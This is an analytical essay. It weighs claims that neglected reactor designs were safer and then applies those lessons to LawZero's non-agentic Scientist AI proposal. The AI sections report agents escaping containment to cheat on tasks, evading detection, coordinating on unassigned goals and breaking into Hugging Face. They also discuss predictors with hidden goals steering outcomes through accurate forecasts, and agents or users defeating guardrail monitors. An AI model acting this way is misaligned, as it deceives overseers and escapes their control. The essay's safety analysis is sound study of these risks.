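In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Seadrift, Texas. A Dow subsidiary had applied in March 2025, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2026). The NRC (2026) called the permit the first for an HTGR in nearly 60 years. Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* reports that the agency had never before approved a pebble-bed core or a reactor that refuels while it runs.

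The staff completed its safety evaluation in October, a month early. As at Kemmerer, the company needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. The final analysis will have to cover the fuel's temperature after a loss of helium, graphite dust, and leaks from the steam generators. The plant needs steam generators because its main product will be steam for the chemical works.

Dow has not yet decided to build the plant. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* reports that X-energy expects Dow to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and that full construction depends on a later, final decision. X-energy still has to finish the design, find suppliers for the components that take longest to make, and prepare the application for an operating licence. When the Department of Energy chose Natrium and the Xe-100 for its demonstration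 programme in 2020, it wanted both to be running by 2027. Dow now expects its reactors to start in the early 2030s, and TerraPower does not expect to finish building Natrium until 2031.

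## How often neglected safer designs are overrated in hindsight

The delays to Natrium and the Xe-100 fit a pattern that Hyman Rickover described in 1953, when he was building the US Navy's first reactors. He said that reactors that exist only on paper are almost always simple, cheap and quick to build, while reactors under construction are complicated, expensive and late. People who say that a safer design lost to the light-water reactor (LWR) often make a similar comparison, between the plans for that design and the LWR's accidents. There are good reasons to discount safety claims for an unbuilt design. But designs that lost can also be underrated, and nobody seems to have counted how often people overrate or underrate them.

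### Rickover's paper reactors

Rickover (1953), in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*, distinguished "academic" reactors from "practical" ones. The designer of an academic reactor can erase mistakes and dismiss practical shortcomings as "mere technical details", while the designer of a practical reactor has to solve them, which takes people, time and money. Rickover thought decision-makers heard too much from designers of academic reactors, who had more time to write reports and spoke confidently because they didn't know what would go wrong.

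His example of an academic reactor was a water-cooled one. Its uranium rods were designed to have simple cladding, sit in high-pressure water at 600°F (about 315°C) and produce at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton. No fuel of this kind had produced more than 4,000. Eight years of work at the American plutonium site at Hanford and related laboratories had not produced a cladding that performed really satisfactorily even at 200°F (93°C).

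The paper reactor in this example was fairly close to the design that later became dominant. According to a modern note on the memo, water-cooled reactors now get more than 60,000 megawatt-days from a ton of fuel. Rickover was right that the details would be hard, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude from them that water-cooled reactors would never work well.

The memo is mainly about cost, size and schedule. Its argument also applies to safety because many of the accidents at the LWR's rivals began with technical details, such as the shape of a thermometer sheath at Monju or the seams of a steel duct at PFR. A designer working on paper would have had little reason to worry about either.

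### Naval backing and lock-in

The best-known scholarly argument that the wrong reactor won comes from the economist Robin Cowan. His *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributed the LWR's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. When utilities began to buy reactors, the LWR was more developed than its rivals. Each new plant then added experience, which made the next LWR a better purchase.

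Economists call this increasing returns, and the result can be lock-in. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia entry by Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), reproduces a numerical example by the economist Brian Arthur. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and so on. Once 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to each of them, but B would have been worth 34 if they had all adopted it instead.

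Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". But Cowan's lock-in argument applies whether the inferiority is in cost, efficiency or safety, so it doesn't show that another reactor would have had fewer or milder accidents. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), a blog post that mentions Cowan, goes further and asserts that the LWR blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical".

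Rickover's views give Cowan some support. Rickover had done most to develop the LWR for submarines, but the Naval Submarine League recounts that when a congressman asked him in April 1957 which civil reactor he would choose, he answered "Gas cooled." The gas-cooled reactors of 1957, however, were not the small helium-cooled modules that now have the best safety case. Sodium-cooled reactors also had an early chance. General Electric began designing a sodium-cooled breeder in 1946, before Rickover's organisation existed, and the Navy later sent a sodium-cooled reactor to sea in the submarine Seawolf.

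Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that lock-in often leads to bad outcomes. In Arthur's example, the owner of B could offer early buyers a discount and recover the money later, and buyers who expected B to spread might choose it from the start. The example also works only if B gains more from each new user than A does. For reactors, this would mean that sodium, helium or molten-salt designs would have improved faster than LWRs with the same experience, and nobody has shown that they would have.

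These objections are weaker for reactors than for consumer goods. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that less is known about lock-in outside private markets, and the navies and governments that paid for early reactors were not ordinary customers. Markets also tend to undervalue safety when the buyer doesn't bear the full cost of an accident, so a utility might reasonably have chosen a cheaper reactor even if people living nearby would have preferred a safer one.

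Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which is the influence of past choices on present ones:

| Degree | Result of the early choice | Was it an avoidable error? |
|---|---|---|
| First | It lasts, but nothing better was available | No |
| Second | People later regret it, but could not have known better at the time | No |
| Third | People could have recognised and chosen something better | Yes |

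The popular story about reactors is a claim of the third degree, which requires that a safer design was available when utilities were choosing and that someone could have known it was safer. The small high-temperature gas-cooled reactor (HTGR) doesn't meet the first requirement, because Siemens proposed its 200 MW module in 1984, six years after the last American order for an LWR. The large HTGRs that utilities could have bought earlier lacked the module's passive cooling. Engineers might have thought of the small module sooner if they had had as much money as the Navy spent on water-cooled reactors, but this is a guess, because nobody did that research.

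### The Dvorak keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. In the usual story, it beat better layouts because typists had already learned it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and a US Navy experiment in the 1940s appeared to show that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days.

In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis describe finding the Navy's report in the possession of a group that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 per cent, while eighteen given more training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the experimenters measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which counted some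 of the improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, ran the experiment himself, according to a later researcher, Earle Strong.

Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the new layout. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, but weaker evidence on which layout a beginner should learn. Ergonomic studies have found differences of only a few per cent between the layouts. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, and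 Galbraith and Kay (2025) also treat the belief that QWERTY is inferior as a misconception.

The keyboard case shows how a claim of superiority can survive for decades when it rests on the inventor's own tests and few people read the original report. That claim was much easier to check than one about reactors, since a keyboard test needs only some typists and a few weeks. Still, one debunked story doesn't show that other stories of lock-in are false.

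### Why an unbuilt design looks safer

An unbuilt design has no accidents on record. Its designers can list the hazards they have thought of, but experience tends to reveal others, such as the AVR's overheated fuel and the uranium that escaped from the MSRE's stored salt. An LWR's known faults include many that its designers missed, so comparing them with the predicted faults of an unbuilt design favours the unbuilt design.

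People also tend to compare designs on the LWR's worst hazard, loss of cooling after shutdown, which is where the alternatives do best. Suppose, for illustration, that this hazard accounts for 60 of every 100 units of an LWR's risk. An alternative that eliminated it but had twice as much risk from everything else would total 80 units and be safer overall. With three times as much risk from everything else, it would total 120 and be more dangerous, but it would still look safer in a comparison based on loss of cooling. Such a comparison leaves out hazards like sodium fires, graphite dust and radioactive off-gas.

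The contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders shows the same problem. Admirers of Betamax usually say it had the better picture. Liebowitz and Margolis report that product tests at the time found no clear difference, and that buyers cared more about recording time. Early Betamax tapes lasted only an hour, which was too short for a film.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a fair assessment of every design would tend to overrate the one ranked highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to come first if the error in its estimate is in its favour.

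The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook illustration in which three options are all really worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option will be disappointed by that amount on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced some figures from a faulty simulation but kept the general finding that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot.

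Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If the true merits of designs follow a bell curve around 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of s, and an estimate v has a typical error of e, the best guess of a design's true merit is

v × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose s is 1. A design on paper has a rating of +2, but there is so little evidence that the typical error is also 2. The best guess of its merit is 2 × 1/(1 + 4), or 0.4. A design that engineers have built and run has a rating of only +1, but its typical error is 0.5, so the best guess of its merit is 1 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The built design is probably better, although its rating is half as high. The paper design would need a rating of +4 for its best guess to reach 0.8.

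Much depends on the value of s. Several readers who commented on the blog post objected that it isn't clear what one should assume beforehand. If reactor designs really differ a lot in safety, a high rating is more likely to be genuine:

| Design | Rating | Typical error | Best guess if s = 1 | Best guess if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | +2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Built | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

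The paper design becomes the better bet once s is above about 1.9. Nobody knows the right value of s for reactors, so the formula can't settle whether a particular design is safer. It does show that a high rating based on little evidence deserves a large discount. The formula also assumes unbiased assessors, so a rating from an enthusiastic designer would need a further discount.

A promising paper design can be worth testing even when the calculation doesn't yet justify relying on it. Even if s is 1, the paper design in the example has about a one-in-three chance of being the better one. If a prototype reduced the typical error to 0.5 and the rating stayed at +2, the best guess would rise to 1.6, twice that of the built design. Argonne's tests at EBR-II checked one important claim, which held up, at least for a small core with metal fuel.

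New LWRs need the same treatment, since the very low core damage frequencies published for them are also estimates.

### Why a losing design can look worse than it was

The formula also raises low ratings. If a prototype is rated −2 after a few bad years, and ratings based on so little evidence have a typical error of 2, the best guess of its type's merit is −0.4. Many judgements of sodium-cooled reactors rest on similarly weak evidence, including faults that engineers later learned to control, such as EBR-I's bowing fuel rods and BN-600's leaks.

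The winning design, meanwhile, gets decades of improvement. Engineers often describe this with a learning curve, in which some measure falls by a fixed percentage each time total experience doubles. Suppose the accident rate of any reactor type falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. LWRs have roughly 40 times as much operating experience as sodium-cooled fast reactors, a difference of just over five doublings. If both types were equally safe at the same level of experience, the sodium-cooled reactors would now look about three times as dangerous.

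The 20 per cent is only an assumption, and the calculation may favour the losing design too much. Some of what LWR operators learned, such as how to train staff and design control rooms, is available to everyone. Experience also can't remove every hazard. Operators can learn to prevent and contain sodium leaks, but sodium will always burn in air.

Nobody can check how much the losing design would have improved over decades of further development, and the improvement might have been slow. Engineers solved the fuel problems in Rickover's water-cooled reactor, but sodium-cooled reactors still had serious trouble with fuel-handling machines more than fifty years after EBR-I started.

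### Cases outside nuclear power

Sometimes a safer alternative does come into wide use after the incumbent has dominated for years, and people can then check the claims made for it. This has happened with programming languages. Programmers have written most operating systems in C and C++, which let a program read or write almost any memory address it calculates. If a program writes past the end of a block of memory, or uses a block it has already released, an attacker may be able to take control of the program. Languages that prevent most of these errors existed for decades, but C and C++ remained dominant because they were fast and so much software already used them.

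Rust is a newer language meant to be about as fast as C++. Its compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, checks which part of the program controls each block of memory and for how long. It rejects most code that could misuse memory, although programmers can turn off some checks in marked sections.

Google (2025) reported that Rust code in Android, its phone operating system, had about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities for its size as Android's C and C++ code. Such flaws fell below 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time that year, compared with more than 70 per cent between 2019 and 2021. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google withdrew Rust changes a quarter as often as changes in C and C++, and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them.

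This is strong evidence that the safer language did what its advocates had promised. The exact ratio is less certain, partly because Google was reporting on its own decision and partly because there were so few flaws in Rust code to count. Rust's protection is also incomplete. *Rust in Android*, a forum summary of Google's results, mentions a memory flaw in Rust code that engineers caught just before release. The thousandfold figure covers only memory flaws, the incumbent's worst hazard, and Rust doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check a password.

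In Android's case, the incumbent improved too. Google (2024) explained that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that they disappear roughly exponentially as people find and fix them. If the average flaw lasts for a time λ, the share of the original flaws remaining after a time t is e^(−t/λ), or about 14 per cent after 2λ. Old C++ code therefore becomes safer if nobody otherwise changes it, so Google could reduce the total number of flaws by writing new code in Rust, without replacing all the old code. This also makes the thousandfold figure more impressive, because Rust code is mostly new and so should have had more flaws.

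Many refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of which are poisonous. Around 1930, manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer in the kitchen because they don't burn and are far less toxic. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to end it. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

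The substitutes for bisphenol A (BPA) are a less settled case. Manufacturers use BPA to make hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and it can imitate the hormone oestrogen. When customers began to avoid it, some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F, close chemical relatives of BPA. Laboratory studies have found that both can also affect hormones, often about as strongly as BPA. A "BPA-free" label is therefore not good evidence that a product is safer, although these studies don't prove that the substitutes do the same harm in people. The label refers to one named hazard, and "inherently safe" should also refer to one named hazard when engineers apply it to a reactor.

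We can't tell from these three cases how often a supposedly safer alternative disappoints. They are just familiar examples, and there is no well-known systematic count. Even if someone had picked them at random and only Rust counted as a success, the 95 per cent range for the true success rate would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. They are also hard to classify, since CFCs probably prevented many poisonings. Manufacturers adopted both CFCs and the BPA substitutes quickly once they wanted them, so neither had been neglected in the way the HTGR was.

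A proper count would have to start with rejected designs, record the safety claims made for them at the time, and then check how each performed. Most of them have no performance record because nobody ever built them.

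## What the reactor record implies for claims that non-agentic AI is safer

Some AI researchers claim, much as advocates of passively safe reactors did, that the industry is building a dangerous kind of system when a safer kind is possible. In their view, the dangerous kind is an agent, which pursues goals by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. The safer kind is non-agentic AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. There is a good argument that the best-known proposal, Scientist AI, would be less likely than an agent to develop hidden goals. But the argument doesn't cover misuse or the agents that people could build around Scientist AI. It is also still what Rickover called a paper reactor, since its developers haven't published results from a working version.

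### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The paper suggests using the system to help scientists with research, to check the actions that AI agents propose and block dangerous ones, and to help researchers build more intelligent AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

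The probabilities come from Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and the data are four times as probable under the first. The first then has a probability of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent. If the first theory gives a 10 per cent chance of rain and the second 60 per cent, the system should answer 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 per cent. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every possible theory, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, the predictor, to approximate it.

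LawZero would also change the training data. Ordinary language models first learn to continue human text, and they may learn to imitate the writers' goals along with their words. LawZero would first convert the text into records of who said what. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, LawZero would record only that the society made this claim. The predictor would have to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the claim is true.

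### The case against agents

Agents have already done serious damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in the recent incidents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

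Bengio thinks that training may explain such behaviour. After learning to imitate people, the most advanced models go through reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust the network to make successful behaviour more likely. The resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Information and control help with almost any goal, so a more capable system is more likely to find ways to gain them, even if nobody asked it to.

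A system that only returned probabilities could not have carried out the attack, because it could not have run programs or contacted a server. But companies give agents these tools because they want AI that can do work. If Scientist AI replaced agents, it would remove the hazard partly by giving up some of their usefulness. If it monitored agents instead, the hazard would remain and the monitor would have to catch it. LawZero's immediate goal is to build such a monitor, which it calls a guardrail.

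### Which hazard the design removes

The IAEA advised using the term "inherently safe" only with respect to a named hazard. For Scientist AI, that hazard is the predictor developing goals that nobody gave it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that contain the predictor.

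The argument depends on a condition called consequence-invariance: training must never reward the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. The developers fix the data beforehand and score the predictor only on how well it matches the probabilities that those data support. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then prove that

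chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, in any group of predictors with about the same training error. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof is simple once one assumes that C has a limit, so the important question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards those mistakes.

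They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, through 100 risky messages each, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that their proof doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underrate this harm in every conversation, R would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required. The same problem arises with two reactor shutdown systems that share a manufacturing fault. It may be worse for neural networks, which apply what they learn from one case to similar cases and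 so tend to repeat their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training objective hardly penalised the relevant errors.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could search for dangerous predictors and show that R is too large, but finding none would not prove that R is small. Lidsky's better argument for passively safe reactors was that engineers could demonstrate their safety instead of calculating it. So far, the argument for Scientist AI is more like the safety argument for a light-water reactor, which relies on a calculated core damage frequency.

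The proof also measures danger by the probabilities the data support, which may differ from the real ones. If the data don't reveal a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it. The AVR's operators had a similar problem when they relied on calculated core temperatures that were more than 200°C too low.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can affect its own outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. An AI that only makes predictions could still influence an election through a published forecast.

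An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why accuracy doesn't prevent this. A counter moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. If the predictor gives a probability between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability, so any prediction in this range is accurate. A predictor with a hidden goal could give 75 per cent whenever the counter was to the left of its target and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right, which would steer the counter towards the target without making any prediction inaccurate.

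The 2025 proposal was to ask the predictor what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the opportunity to steer events, but the answer may be wrong in the real world once people act on it. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the effects of releasing each possible answer. If several answers would prove correct, separate code chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. This is better than leaving the choice to a neural network, but someone still has to write the rules. If two election forecasts would each come true if released, and they favour different candidates, no rule based on accuracy can choose between them.

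Consequence-invariance gives only partial protection. In the example of the counter, a predictor with this property would have to treat left and right as mirror images, so it couldn't steer the counter to a target five steps to the right of zero. It could still steer the counter to zero, because swapping left and right leaves that target in the same place. Bengio and colleagues point this out and say they have not analysed how much protection such symmetries would give in practice. They require the property only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

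### Goals that arise during training

Training might also produce a network that pursues a goal it was never rewarded for pursuing. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its plan in its explanations or keep making coordinated errors, which the training objective penalises. They also argue that with enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest probabilities, so any hidden goal would eventually be unable to affect its answers.

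This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in agents, whose training directly rewards getting results. It isn't a reason to expect none, since the developers will always have to stop training before the predictor is perfect. Bengio and colleagues also answer several related objections:

| Objection | Reply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The network may know things that its answers don't reveal | It must explain its reasoning in plain statements, and each statement affects the final probability | Knowledge that it can't put into words |
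| Most text contains claims, not verified facts | Whenever someone asserts X, the system must also estimate whether X is true | Whether this works in subjects with few verified facts |
| Exact calculation is impossible | Leave safety margins and withhold uncertain answers | How large the margins need to be |
| Many moral claims have no agreed truth | Record only who made them | People still have to decide what counts as harm |

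### What people could build around the predictor

In LawZero's design, the guardrail is a second use of the same predictor. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer, p₁, and if it doesn't, p₀. It withholds the answer if

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin. Suppose releasing the answer would give a 30 per cent chance of harm, compared with 1 per cent otherwise. The left side is then about 3.7, and the system should refuse.

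The rule checks one answer at a time, so small risks can accumulate. If α is 0.1 and each answer adds 0.05, the system will release every answer. If the effects add up, 100 such answers would raise the chance of harm from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget shared across all the answers, but leave the details to future work.

The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question about toxins, but stopping an agent halfway through a task could itself be dangerous. Reactor designers have a similar problem, because fuel keeps producing decay heat after shutdown. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a safe default action.

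A programmer could easily turn a predictor into an agent by writing a short program that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the best one. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor still had none. People could read the goal in the program, which is an advantage over today's agents. But if the goal is harmful, being able to read it would only help people explain the harm, not prevent it. The program would also tend to choose actions whose chances of success the predictor had overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

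LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that even a safe method could be misused and needs strong governance. The risk of misuse, like the weapons risk from a reactor's fuel cycle, depends on both who has the technology and how well it works.

A guardrail for someone else's agent is harder to make reliable, because the agent can keep trying. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If an agent proposes 1,000 harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. Bengio told the Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the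 companies whose systems it wants to monitor.

### What LawZero has built and tested

By November 2026, LawZero's list of research included the two main papers on Scientist AI, a non-technical overview and one set of experiments. The experiments used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, so some models might be able to tell when they are in training. The experiments provide useful evidence about the risks of existing models, but they don't test Scientist AI.

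Even the method for converting text into records of who said what still needs testing. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists a LawZero project to find out whether this method reduces biases when some of the text comes from unreliable AI agents. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

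LawZero expects its system to become safer as developers use more computing power, because more computing power brings the predictor closer to the honest probabilities. Passive cooling, by contrast, stops working if an HTGR gets too big. If LawZero is right, this would be a major advantage, but only tests on predictors of increasing size could confirm it. EBR-II's success did not show how a much larger sodium-cooled reactor would behave, and LawZero has not yet reported even a small-scale test.

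Commercial pressure could also change the predictor's design, as it did with large HTGRs, which lost their passive cooling. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, which may have learned to imitate human goals. But training a predictor from scratch to match the best agents would be very expensive. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not decided what its final product would be. One of its executives hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build LawZero's methods into their existing models. That might make those models safer, but the mathematical argument, as written, would not apply to them.

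As a cheaper experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their method to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This could show whether the method has any of the promised effect, but it would not prove that a predictor trained from scratch is safe.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Reactors are a better comparison than weapons for a claim about safer design, but they differ from AI in several important ways.

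Engineers can measure the physical quantities that passive cooling depends on, such as the sodium temperatures at EBR-II, but there is no agreed measure of agency. LawZero thinks agency depends on a system's means of acting, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is, all of which are matters of degree. Developers can limit the means of acting by withholding tools, but they have no way to measure how strongly a network pursues goals. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is also hard to check from a system's behaviour, though they hope to design a training objective that guarantees it.

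Unlike decay heat in a reactor, an agent or a malicious user can study a guardrail and search for harmful requests that it approves. In this respect, a guardrail is more like the safeguards against weapons proliferation than like a reactor's cooling system.

People can also copy and change software almost immediately. Repairs to Monju's sodium pipes and Joyo's bent assembly each took more than three years, while a developer could correct a faulty guardrail everywhere in a day. But anyone with a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail just as quickly, whereas nobody can turn a small HTGR into a large one without rebuilding it. Copies also share the same flaws, so a million of them could fail in the same way at the same time.

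Software is much cheaper to test than reactors. If a guardrail blocked all of 3 million independently chosen harmful plans, then by the rule of three it would probably miss fewer than one in a million plans of the same kind. No type of reactor could build up a record like that. But the result would apply only to that version of the guardrail and to plans like those tested, and a more capable agent might produce different ones.
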